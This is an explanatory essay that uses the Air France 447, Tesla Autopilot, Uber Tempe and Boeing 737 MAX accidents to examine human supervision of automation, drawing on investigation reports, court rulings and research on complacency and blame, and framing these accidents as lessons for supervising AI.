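# Aviation and driving automation accidents as lessons for supervising AI

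## Air France 447: pilots and automation studied as one system

In several fatal crashes between 2009 and 2019, automation did much of the flying or driving while a person remained responsible. Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot died in crashes from 2016 onward, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. Writers on AI now cite these accidents as evidence on whether a human supervisor can catch a machine's mistakes.

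Modern cockpits usually rely on what engineers call supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person watches it, redirects it and takes over when needed. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the weakness of this arrangement, mainly with industrial plants in mind. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person. They leave the person whatever they could not automate, usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at watching when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a sense of what the process is currently doing, which operators build up by controlling it themselves. A takeover also tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong, so operators need more skill than normal even though they have had less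 practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's argument is about the accidents that remain after a system is automated. It does not imply that automation makes the system more dangerous overall, and commercial flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated.

Also in 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed cognitive systems engineering, a new approach to the study and design of systems in which people and machines do cognitive work together. They treated the people and machines as one unit, which they came to call a joint cognitive system, and asked how that unit keeps or loses control. Accident analysts had tended to treat the operator and the machine as separate components and ask which of them had failed. An analyst following Hollnagel and Woods would instead try to explain a pilot's wrong action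 by examining the displays, the training and the behavior of the automation.

Researchers in the field call it an automation surprise when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot easily explain. Observability is how easily a supervisor can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily the supervisor can change or stop it.

The flight director of the Airbus A330 illustrates all of this. It shows two green crossbars in the middle of each pilot's main display, and a pilot who keeps them centered follows the path the computers have calculated. According to the *Final Report* (2012) on the Air France crash by the BEA, the French civil aviation investigation bureau, the bars disappear when the computers lack two valid sets of speed data and return automatically when the data recover. They may return in a different mode, so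 bars that had guided the pilot to hold a cruising altitude now guide the pilot into a steady climb. A pilot who notices the aircraft climbing and cannot say why has experienced an automation surprise. Only a short text label shows the new mode, so observability is poor. Directability is good because the pilot can turn the bars off with one button, but the pilot has to know there is a reason to press it.

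### The last four and a half minutes

Air France flight 447, an A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris at 22:29 UTC on 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. At about 2:00 UTC the captain handed over to two copilots and went to rest. The copilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32, was flying and had 807 hours on the A330 and the related A340. The copilot in the left-hand seat, aged 37, was monitoring and had 4,479 hours on those aircraft. The autopilot was holding 35,000 feet as the aircraft crossed the belt of storms near the equator. At about 2:08 the copilots turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather on the radar.

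An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The A330 has three, and shortly after 2:10 ice crystals probably clogged them all. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The copilot on the right said "I have the controls".

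The same false readings removed the plane's protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. On the A330, the pilots' sidesticks send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called control laws. Under normal law, the computers hold the angle of attack below the stall even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. If the speed they use drops by more than 30 knots in one second, they switch to alternate law, which lacks that protection. Alternate law keeps the stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall" followed by a sound like a cricket.

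The pilots needed to do very little at that moment. The BEA simulated the flight without the copilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with small changes in pitch and altitude. Instead, the copilot countered the roll with large side-to-side inputs and also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly twice. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed as it gained height. His colleague called out "we've lost the speeds", read fault messages aloud in no clear order, then noticed the climb and told him several times to go down. The copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

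At 2:10:51, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall. When the captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

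Within seconds of his return the warning stopped, although the aircraft was now deep in the stall. The computers reject the angle-of-attack readings as unreliable when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms. The steep fall disturbed the airflow at the probes, which made the measured speeds drop below this limit. At about 2:12:17 the copilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct movement. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning came back. The BEA found that at least twice he responded to the returning warning by pulling up, which was the wrong movement but silenced it.

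The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Nobody on the recording mentioned the stall warning. Nearly all the evidence for every later explanation comes from the recorders, which lay on the seabed until May 2011.

### Competing explanations

The simplest explanation is that the crew lost track of what the aircraft was doing and could not fly it by hand. Psychologists call the first problem a loss of situation awareness, meaning a failure to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. The flight recorder data strongly support this explanation. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right-hand one for 61 at most. Airbus and Air France had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switch off the automatic systems, including the flight director,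 and set a known pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for it. The training records also support the explanation. Neither copilot had received in-flight training at high altitude in hand-flying or in this procedure. Their simulator stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, and trainees expected the stall warning.

The BEA ranked the copilots' actions high among the causes but also examined what the cockpit had shown them. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew received no message saying so. The fault display listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and gave a maximum speed but no minimum. That may have led the copilot flying the plane to fear going too fast. Fifty-one seconds into the long stall warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the thrust to idle. The flight director may also have misled him. Its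 bars returned four seconds before that warning began, in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and stayed for 53 seconds. His colleague could not easily see how he was moving his sidestick, which was on the far side of the cockpit.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, treat awareness as belonging to the system of crew, displays and aircraft, and so reject the question of which pilot lost it. In their model, the system maintains awareness through "transactions", exchanges of information among people and machines. Three analysts worked through the BEA's analysis of the accident and a translation of the cockpit recording. For each of three phases, they drew a network of the concepts involved and listed those that the crew or the cockpit systems lacked. Many of the gaps arose in exchanges involving at least one machine. The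 probes passed false speeds to the computers before any person was involved, the fault display never gave the reason for the autopilot's disconnection, and neither the copilot nor his sidestick made it clear to his colleague that he was pulling back. Salmon and colleagues therefore prefer remedies aimed at these exchanges, such as feedback through the sidesticks, to retraining or punishing individuals.

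Their method has limits, some of which they acknowledge. The networks are built from the BEA's account, so they add no independent facts about the flight. Separate codings matched on 91 percent of the concepts present but only 75 percent of the missing ones, and the argument depends on the missing ones. The networks also cannot show which gap, if filled, would have saved the aircraft. The thesis that only systems lose awareness is closer to a definition than a finding, since someone who thinks that pilots have awareness of their own could accept every gap on the list. The list is still useful because it shows how much of what the pilots did not know was also missing from their displays.

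A third account stays closer to Bainbridge. In *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) argue that the measures that make flying safe also erode the ability to handle disturbances. Automation keeps pilots well inside the flight envelope, the combinations of speed, altitude and angle of attack at which an aircraft can fly safely, so they gain almost no experience near its edges. When the automation disconnects, they can find themselves there within seconds, without the protection they are used to. To trace this on flight 447, the researchers merged the BEA's data with a book by an A330 pilot into a timeline of 118 rows, then marked each point at which the equipment, the aircraft or the crew passed a limit. Ice exceeded the capacity of the probe heaters, the disconnection was beyond the pilots' experience, and their response took the aircraft out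 of its envelope, where several instruments became erratic.

The timeline documents this cascade well, but it cannot show that the pilots' skills had eroded, because it contains no measure of how well they had once been able to fly by hand. For evidence of erosion, Oliver and colleagues rely on earlier research and on a 2013 safety notice in which the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that continuous use of automatic flight could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft. Researchers have since tested skill loss more directly, in aviation and elsewhere. The BEA's training records suggest a slightly different problem. The copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may have had little skill there to lose. Automation had removed the chance to practice in either case, but a refresher course helps only pilots who have already learned the skill.

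### What happened to other crews

Other A330s had lost their speed readings to ice before Flight 447, and the earlier cases allow a rough test of these explanations. The BEA studied thirteen such cases on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected in all thirteen, and in twelve the aircraft stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. Stall warnings sounded in nine. Every crew kept the aircraft within its flight envelope. Apart from some deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet.

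The crash is hard to attribute to cockpit design alone, because earlier crews had much the same displays and the same missing message about the speeds, and they landed safely. The gaps that Salmon and colleagues list were therefore not enough to cause a crash by themselves. Flight 447 differed from those earlier flights in the copilot's sustained nose-up input. The BEA thought his first pull was fairly easy to understand as a startled reaction, perhaps to a false indication that the aircraft had lost about 300 feet. It could only offer possible reasons why he kept pulling, including that he had earlier wanted to climb out of the cloud and that he was too overloaded to attend to pitch.

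The same incidents also count against blaming this crew alone, because other competent crews made some of the same mistakes. The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four had not recognized that their airspeed readings were unreliable. In a wider set of seventeen events, many crews had thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. The startled pull on the stick also had a precedent. On a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM, which was not among the thirteen, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. They then responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose firmly down, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

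Thirteen safe outcomes are also weaker evidence than they may seem. Even if one crew in ten would lose control after such a failure, thirteen crews in a row would all keep control about a quarter of the time. The sample was not random either, since the BEA could study only flights for which it had enough data.

According to Oliver and colleagues, Air France captains reported nine cases of icing and unreliable speed readings between May 2008 and March 2009. Airbus advised pilots to follow the procedure. In April 2009 Air France decided to fit a probe more resistant to icing across its long-haul A330 and A340 fleet. The first batch arrived six days before the crash, and flight 447 still had the old type. Until the probes were replaced, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities relied on the procedure to contain the risk. Nobody had noticed that crews were not using it, because the flights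 had ended safely. This is better evidence that safe operation hides weaknesses than anything known about the copilots' skills.

### Would stall protection have saved the aircraft?

Normal law guards against a sustained pull on the stick, so the crash might not have happened if the computers had kept that protection. The timing gives this idea some support. By 2:10:46 at the latest, five seconds before the long stall warning began, two of the three speed readings were correct again and agreed with each other. The computers nevertheless stayed in alternate law until impact. If they had returned to normal law as soon as two readings matched, the protection might have been working again before the stall.

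But two readings can match and both be wrong, as they were when crews re-engaged the autopilot in two of the thirteen earlier incidents. False speeds can also impair a safeguard like the stall warning on flight 447, whose threshold depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound. In the first seconds after the disconnection, falsely low Mach values probably raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and cut off a warning that should have kept sounding. A protection that used the same values could have acted too late. Bad angle-of-attack data can disable a protection altogether. In November 2008, blocked sensors prevented an Airbus A320's stall protection from working during an improvised demonstration, and the crew lost control. On the 737 MAX, a false reading instead activated automation that pushed the nose down.

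Handing control back when the data fail is therefore defensible, provided that the pilots understand what they are taking over. The pilots of flight 447 may not have understood. The left-hand copilot read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thought that his colleague might not have grasped what it meant and might have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. If so, years of reliable protection had helped make the stall warning hard to believe.

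### The court rulings

The BEA investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame. The French courts considered blame separately, trying Air France and Airbus for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been negligent, but that no certain causal link between their negligence and the crash had been proved.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal and convicted both companies, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash. That goes further than the BEA, which kept the copilots' inputs among the causes. The two positions are compatible because a court may place all the legal fault on the companies that chose the probes, the training and the displays, even though a pilot's action is part of the physical chain of events. The only remaining appeal in France is to the Cour de cassation,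 the highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law and does not retry the facts.

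## What investigators found about Tesla Autopilot and the Uber crash in Tempe

The pilots of flight 447 were professionals, and they had more than four minutes before impact. People who supervise a car usually have a few seconds, and most have had no training for it.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for noticing hazards. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Its cruise control holds a set speed or a set gap behind the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane.

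In Tempe, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing Volvo XC90s fitted with a Level 4 system, intended to drive mapped routes without human monitoring. The system handled turns, lane changes and traffic lights, but it was unfinished, so Uber paid a safety operator to sit at the wheel and catch the system's mistakes. A Tesla driver, by contrast, is a customer using a finished product that is designed to be supervised. Both arrangements are forms of supervisory control and require a person to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the driving.

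### Four Autopilot crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. Its first Autopilot case was a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Model S traveling at 74 mph hit the side of a semitrailer turning left across its path and went underneath, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Tesla had designed the car to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, not ones crossing in front of it. The car never registered the truck, so it gave no warning and did not brake. The driver did not react either, although he may have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and respond.

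Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the steering system detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them.

Nobody has established what he was doing instead. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stated in a 2024 policy brief that he was watching a film. That claim comes from press interviews with the truck driver, who said he had heard a film playing but had not seen it. The NTSB found no evidence that any of the Tesla driver's devices was in use at the time, but damage made the examination of his phone and one laptop inconclusive, so he could have been watching a film.

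The board gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because the design let the Tesla driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel, and the weight of resting hands was enough to register. The board considered torque a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Drivers could also go a long time without touching the wheel before Autopilot warned them. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after one to five minutes, and at lower speeds there was generally no warning.

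The other part concerned where drivers could use Autopilot. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways with entry and exit ramps, where trucks do not normally turn across traffic, but the software did not enforce this. It let the driver use Autopilot on two roads without such ramps, and on the second it would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged.

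The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, had taken a different view. In January 2017, it closed a preliminary inquiry covering 43,781 Teslas (*Automatic vehicle control systems*, 2017). It found no defect because no manufacturer it contacted had designed its emergency braking to handle crossing traffic. The two agencies agreed about what the car had done, but NHTSA had examined whether the system worked as designed, while the NTSB examined whether the design suited the way people would use it.

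On 22 January 2018, a Tesla hit a fire truck on a freeway in Culver City, California, injuring nobody. The crash helps to separate the board's two criticisms, because Tesla intended drivers to use Autopilot on freeways. The fire truck was standing across the carpool lane after an earlier accident, and the vehicle ahead of the Tesla changed lanes to avoid it three to four seconds before the crash. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated from 21 to 31 mph, toward the 80 mph its driver had set. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla detected the fire truck 0.49 seconds before impact, too late for its warning to help, and its emergency braking never activated.

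Autopilot was on for about 29 minutes of that trip. It detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time and detected no contact in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. Tesla had shortened some warning intervals after Williston, but in slow freeway traffic this version still allowed drivers to go ten minutes without touching the wheel. The driver told investigators that he had been resting a hand lightly on the wheel. If so, the sensor missed it. This time the NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause itself, along with the driver's inattention, his overreliance on the system and his use of it against Tesla's guidance.

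The next case was a fatal crash on 23 March 2018 on a freeway in Mountain View, California. Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the triangular area between the highway and an exit. The car accelerated to about 71 mph and hit the end of a concrete barrier without braking or warning the driver. It had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the final minute, but not in the last six seconds. His phone records showed that a game was in use, and he had earlier told relatives that Autopilot had veered toward the same spot. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car off its path because of the system's limitations, and the driver failing to respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was probably distracted by the game. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

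The fourth crash closely resembled the first. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 struck a truck that was crossing the highway from a private road. The car did not detect the truck, and the driver died. He had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier, and the car registered no hands on the wheel for nearly eight seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. The contributing factors now included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions, as the board had asked it to in 2017, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers did so.

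The hands-off times are weak evidence of inattention because wheel contact does not reliably show whether a driver is watching the road. The eight seconds without contact at Delray Beach are especially weak evidence. The fact that none of the four drivers braked or steered away from a hazard in front of them is stronger evidence. The four cases also cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent overall. That would require data on how far people drive with it and under what conditions, a need the NTSB had raised as a safety issue after Williston.

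### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit, multilane road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test vehicle was approaching at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the vehicle's data and footage from a camera facing the operator to reconstruct what happened next.

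| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward the center console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object. The system treats it as new and stationary. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object. The predicted path alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane. |
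| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, first stationary, then traveling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle, fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay on braking begins. |
| 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alert sounds as the system starts to plan a gradual slowdown. |
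| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph. |

The system detected Herzberg early but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not use her steady movement to predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian.

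Uber had added the one-second delay because the system often detected emergencies that did not exist, and unnecessary hard braking is dangerous. During the delay, the system checked the hazard while the operator was supposed to take over, but it did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. Afterward, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

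Removing the delay would have done little by itself, because the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 meters per second squared for each second. Braking that started 1.2 seconds before impact would have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed. The system lost more time in the four seconds before that, when it was detecting Herzberg but predicting her path wrongly.

Volvo's own safety system might have made up for the error. The XC90 came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo had worried that the two radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors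 and came from the manufacturer, although a British research center got broadly similar results with a dummy on a test track. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system had priority. Within nine months, it was testing with Volvo's braking switched on.

### Complacency and the company

The safety operator, the remaining safeguard, was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she glanced down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. According to streaming service records, a television program was playing on her account throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash.

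The board described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked well. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Experiments and accident studies have found complacency among air traffic controllers, pilots and ship's crews. People are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare, so they can become less attentive when supervising a more reliable system.

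The term explains a lapse in attention more easily than it explains her decision to stream a program for a whole trip, which broke a rule she knew. But she was not unusual in breaking it. Uber caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it checked the cabin videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. A rate cannot be calculated from those 18 cases, but managers should have realized from them that the rule was not enough. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

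Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. A second person might have seen Herzberg and would have made it harder for the operator to watch a phone. The tablet showed the route and the car's position on it, which was little help in supervising the system. Directability was good, since touching the brake or wheel returned control at once, but observability was poor, because even an attentive operator had no display showing that the system kept reclassifying an object ahead.

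The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also did the safety manager's job, despite having no background in safety management. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, suggested that the company had become complacent too, and had dropped the second operator partly because everything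 was going so well.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber criminally, but in August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

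Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in a 2019 article, which also discusses Air France 447, that the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organization behind it. Her claim is that responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over the system's behavior, though it is often simplified to say that blame falls on the person with the least control.

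The Tempe crash supports the claim about where blame goes, at least in criminal law. Vasquez had no say in the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to remove the second operator, and she was the only person prosecuted. The crash fits the claim about control less well, because in the last few seconds she had more power to prevent the death than anyone else, and watching the road was her main task. A much clearer example would be an operator who was watching the road and still could not stop in time.

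The evidence about Vasquez's phone use was also less settled than the NTSB's account suggests. She told its investigators that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Her lawyers later argued that the program was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a company phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the accounts. If her lawyers were right, she was still looking away from the road, but Uber would bear more responsibility for the distraction.

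Uber also faced blame in other ways. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and the NTSB directed a recommendation at the company but none at individual operators. Courts don't always protect organizations either, as the 2026 conviction of Air France and Airbus shows. Elish's idea is more useful as a warning about what investigators may overlook than as a way to predict who will be punished.

### The Autopilot recall and later verdicts

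NHTSA eventually adopted much of the NTSB's view of Autopilot. In August 2021 it opened a new investigation after several Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, as one had in Culver City. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but it released a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from suitable highways, and suspended drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

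When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers played an apparent role. In 59 of the 109 frontal collisions with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that would operate almost anywhere. It now treated misuse that a manufacturer could foresee as part of the design problem, whereas in 2017 it had treated misuse as largely separate from whether a vehicle was defective.

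NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Tesla had reported 20 further crashes in cars that already had the update. These crashes do not prove that the recall failed, because even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash. But owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it, so that part was least likely to reach the drivers who needed it most.

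Juries have reached different verdicts on Tesla's responsibility. Two California juries found for the company in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, in which a Model S ran through an intersection and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The jury assigned him 67 percent of the responsibility and Tesla 33 percent. With punitive damages, Tesla's share came to about $243 million, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Like the NTSB, the jury held the driver mainly responsible but also faulted the design.

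California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" had misled buyers. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing in early 2026.

The argument over who was in control continues. In June 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a woman, and NHTSA began a special investigation (dpa-AFX, *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas*, 2026). *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of Autopilot's role, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has denied that it had any influence. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). On 3 September Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification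 that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

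## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: automation acting on a false reading

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Two aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. By contrast, the automation on flight 447 handed control back to the pilots, and Uber's system gave up control as soon as the operator touched the wheel or the brake. MCAS has since become a common example in debates about whether AI systems will do what their designers intend.

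### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the older 737 it is based on. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to counteract this.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control pitch from moment to moment with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. They also trim the aircraft by adjusting the angle of the whole stabilizer, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without steady pressure on the column. If the stabilizer is far out of position, a pilot has to pull or push hard on the column to stay level. Thumb switches on the control wheels run an electric motor that moves the stabilizer. Two cutout switches disconnect the motor, but the pilots can still trim by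 turning a wheel by hand.

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each activation could move the stabilizer nose-down for about ten seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their thumb switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS activated again. When the sensor in use was stuck on a high value, each correction by the pilots led to another activation.

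Boeing first designed MCAS for the middle of the aircraft's speed range. In March 2016 it decided to extend the function to low speeds, to improve handling near a stall. Slower air exerts less force on the stabilizer, so MCAS had to move it further, and Boeing roughly quadrupled the limit on each activation, to 2.5 degrees. This gave MCAS much more authority, meaning power to act without the pilots' approval or against their input. Boeing's pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator, and the company kept the earlier hazard rating for MCAS.

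Airline pilots did not know about MCAS. After the first crash, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, noted that the MAX's flight manual and training contained no information about it.

### Two Lion Air flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) states that the replacement sensor was off by 21 degrees and that the installation test did not reveal the error.

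The aircraft then flew to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff and continued for the whole flight. Alerts showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew countered it several times before the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost at once, so he disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

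After landing, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An alert that the two angle-of-attack readings disagreed would have pointed to the sensor, but it was not available on the aircraft. Lion Air therefore sent the aircraft out the next morning with the same fault, and the new crew had no report that the cutout switches had worked.

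Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway. About a minute after takeoff, the captain asked the first officer for the memorized actions for unreliable airspeed. The first officer was also talking to air traffic control, and more than three and a half minutes passed before he found the checklist and began reading it. By then MCAS had activated once. The pilots had extended the flaps again, which disables MCAS, but they could not have known that. They soon retracted the flaps, and MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes.

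The captain kept countering MCAS. At one point it moved the stabilizer from 6.19 units to 4.67 in six seconds, and he trimmed it back to 6.27 in about eight. Then he asked the first officer to take control. The next activation moved the stabilizer two units, and the first officer trimmed for one second, recovering a tenth of a unit. Within 50 seconds the stabilizer was almost fully nose-down, the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute. Neither pilot had used the cutout switches when the aircraft hit the Java Sea about eleven minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

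### Why the procedure failed on Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines distributed information about MCAS through an electronic system called Logipad. The BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* (2023) notes that this gave the airline no way to confirm that its pilots had read and understood the information.

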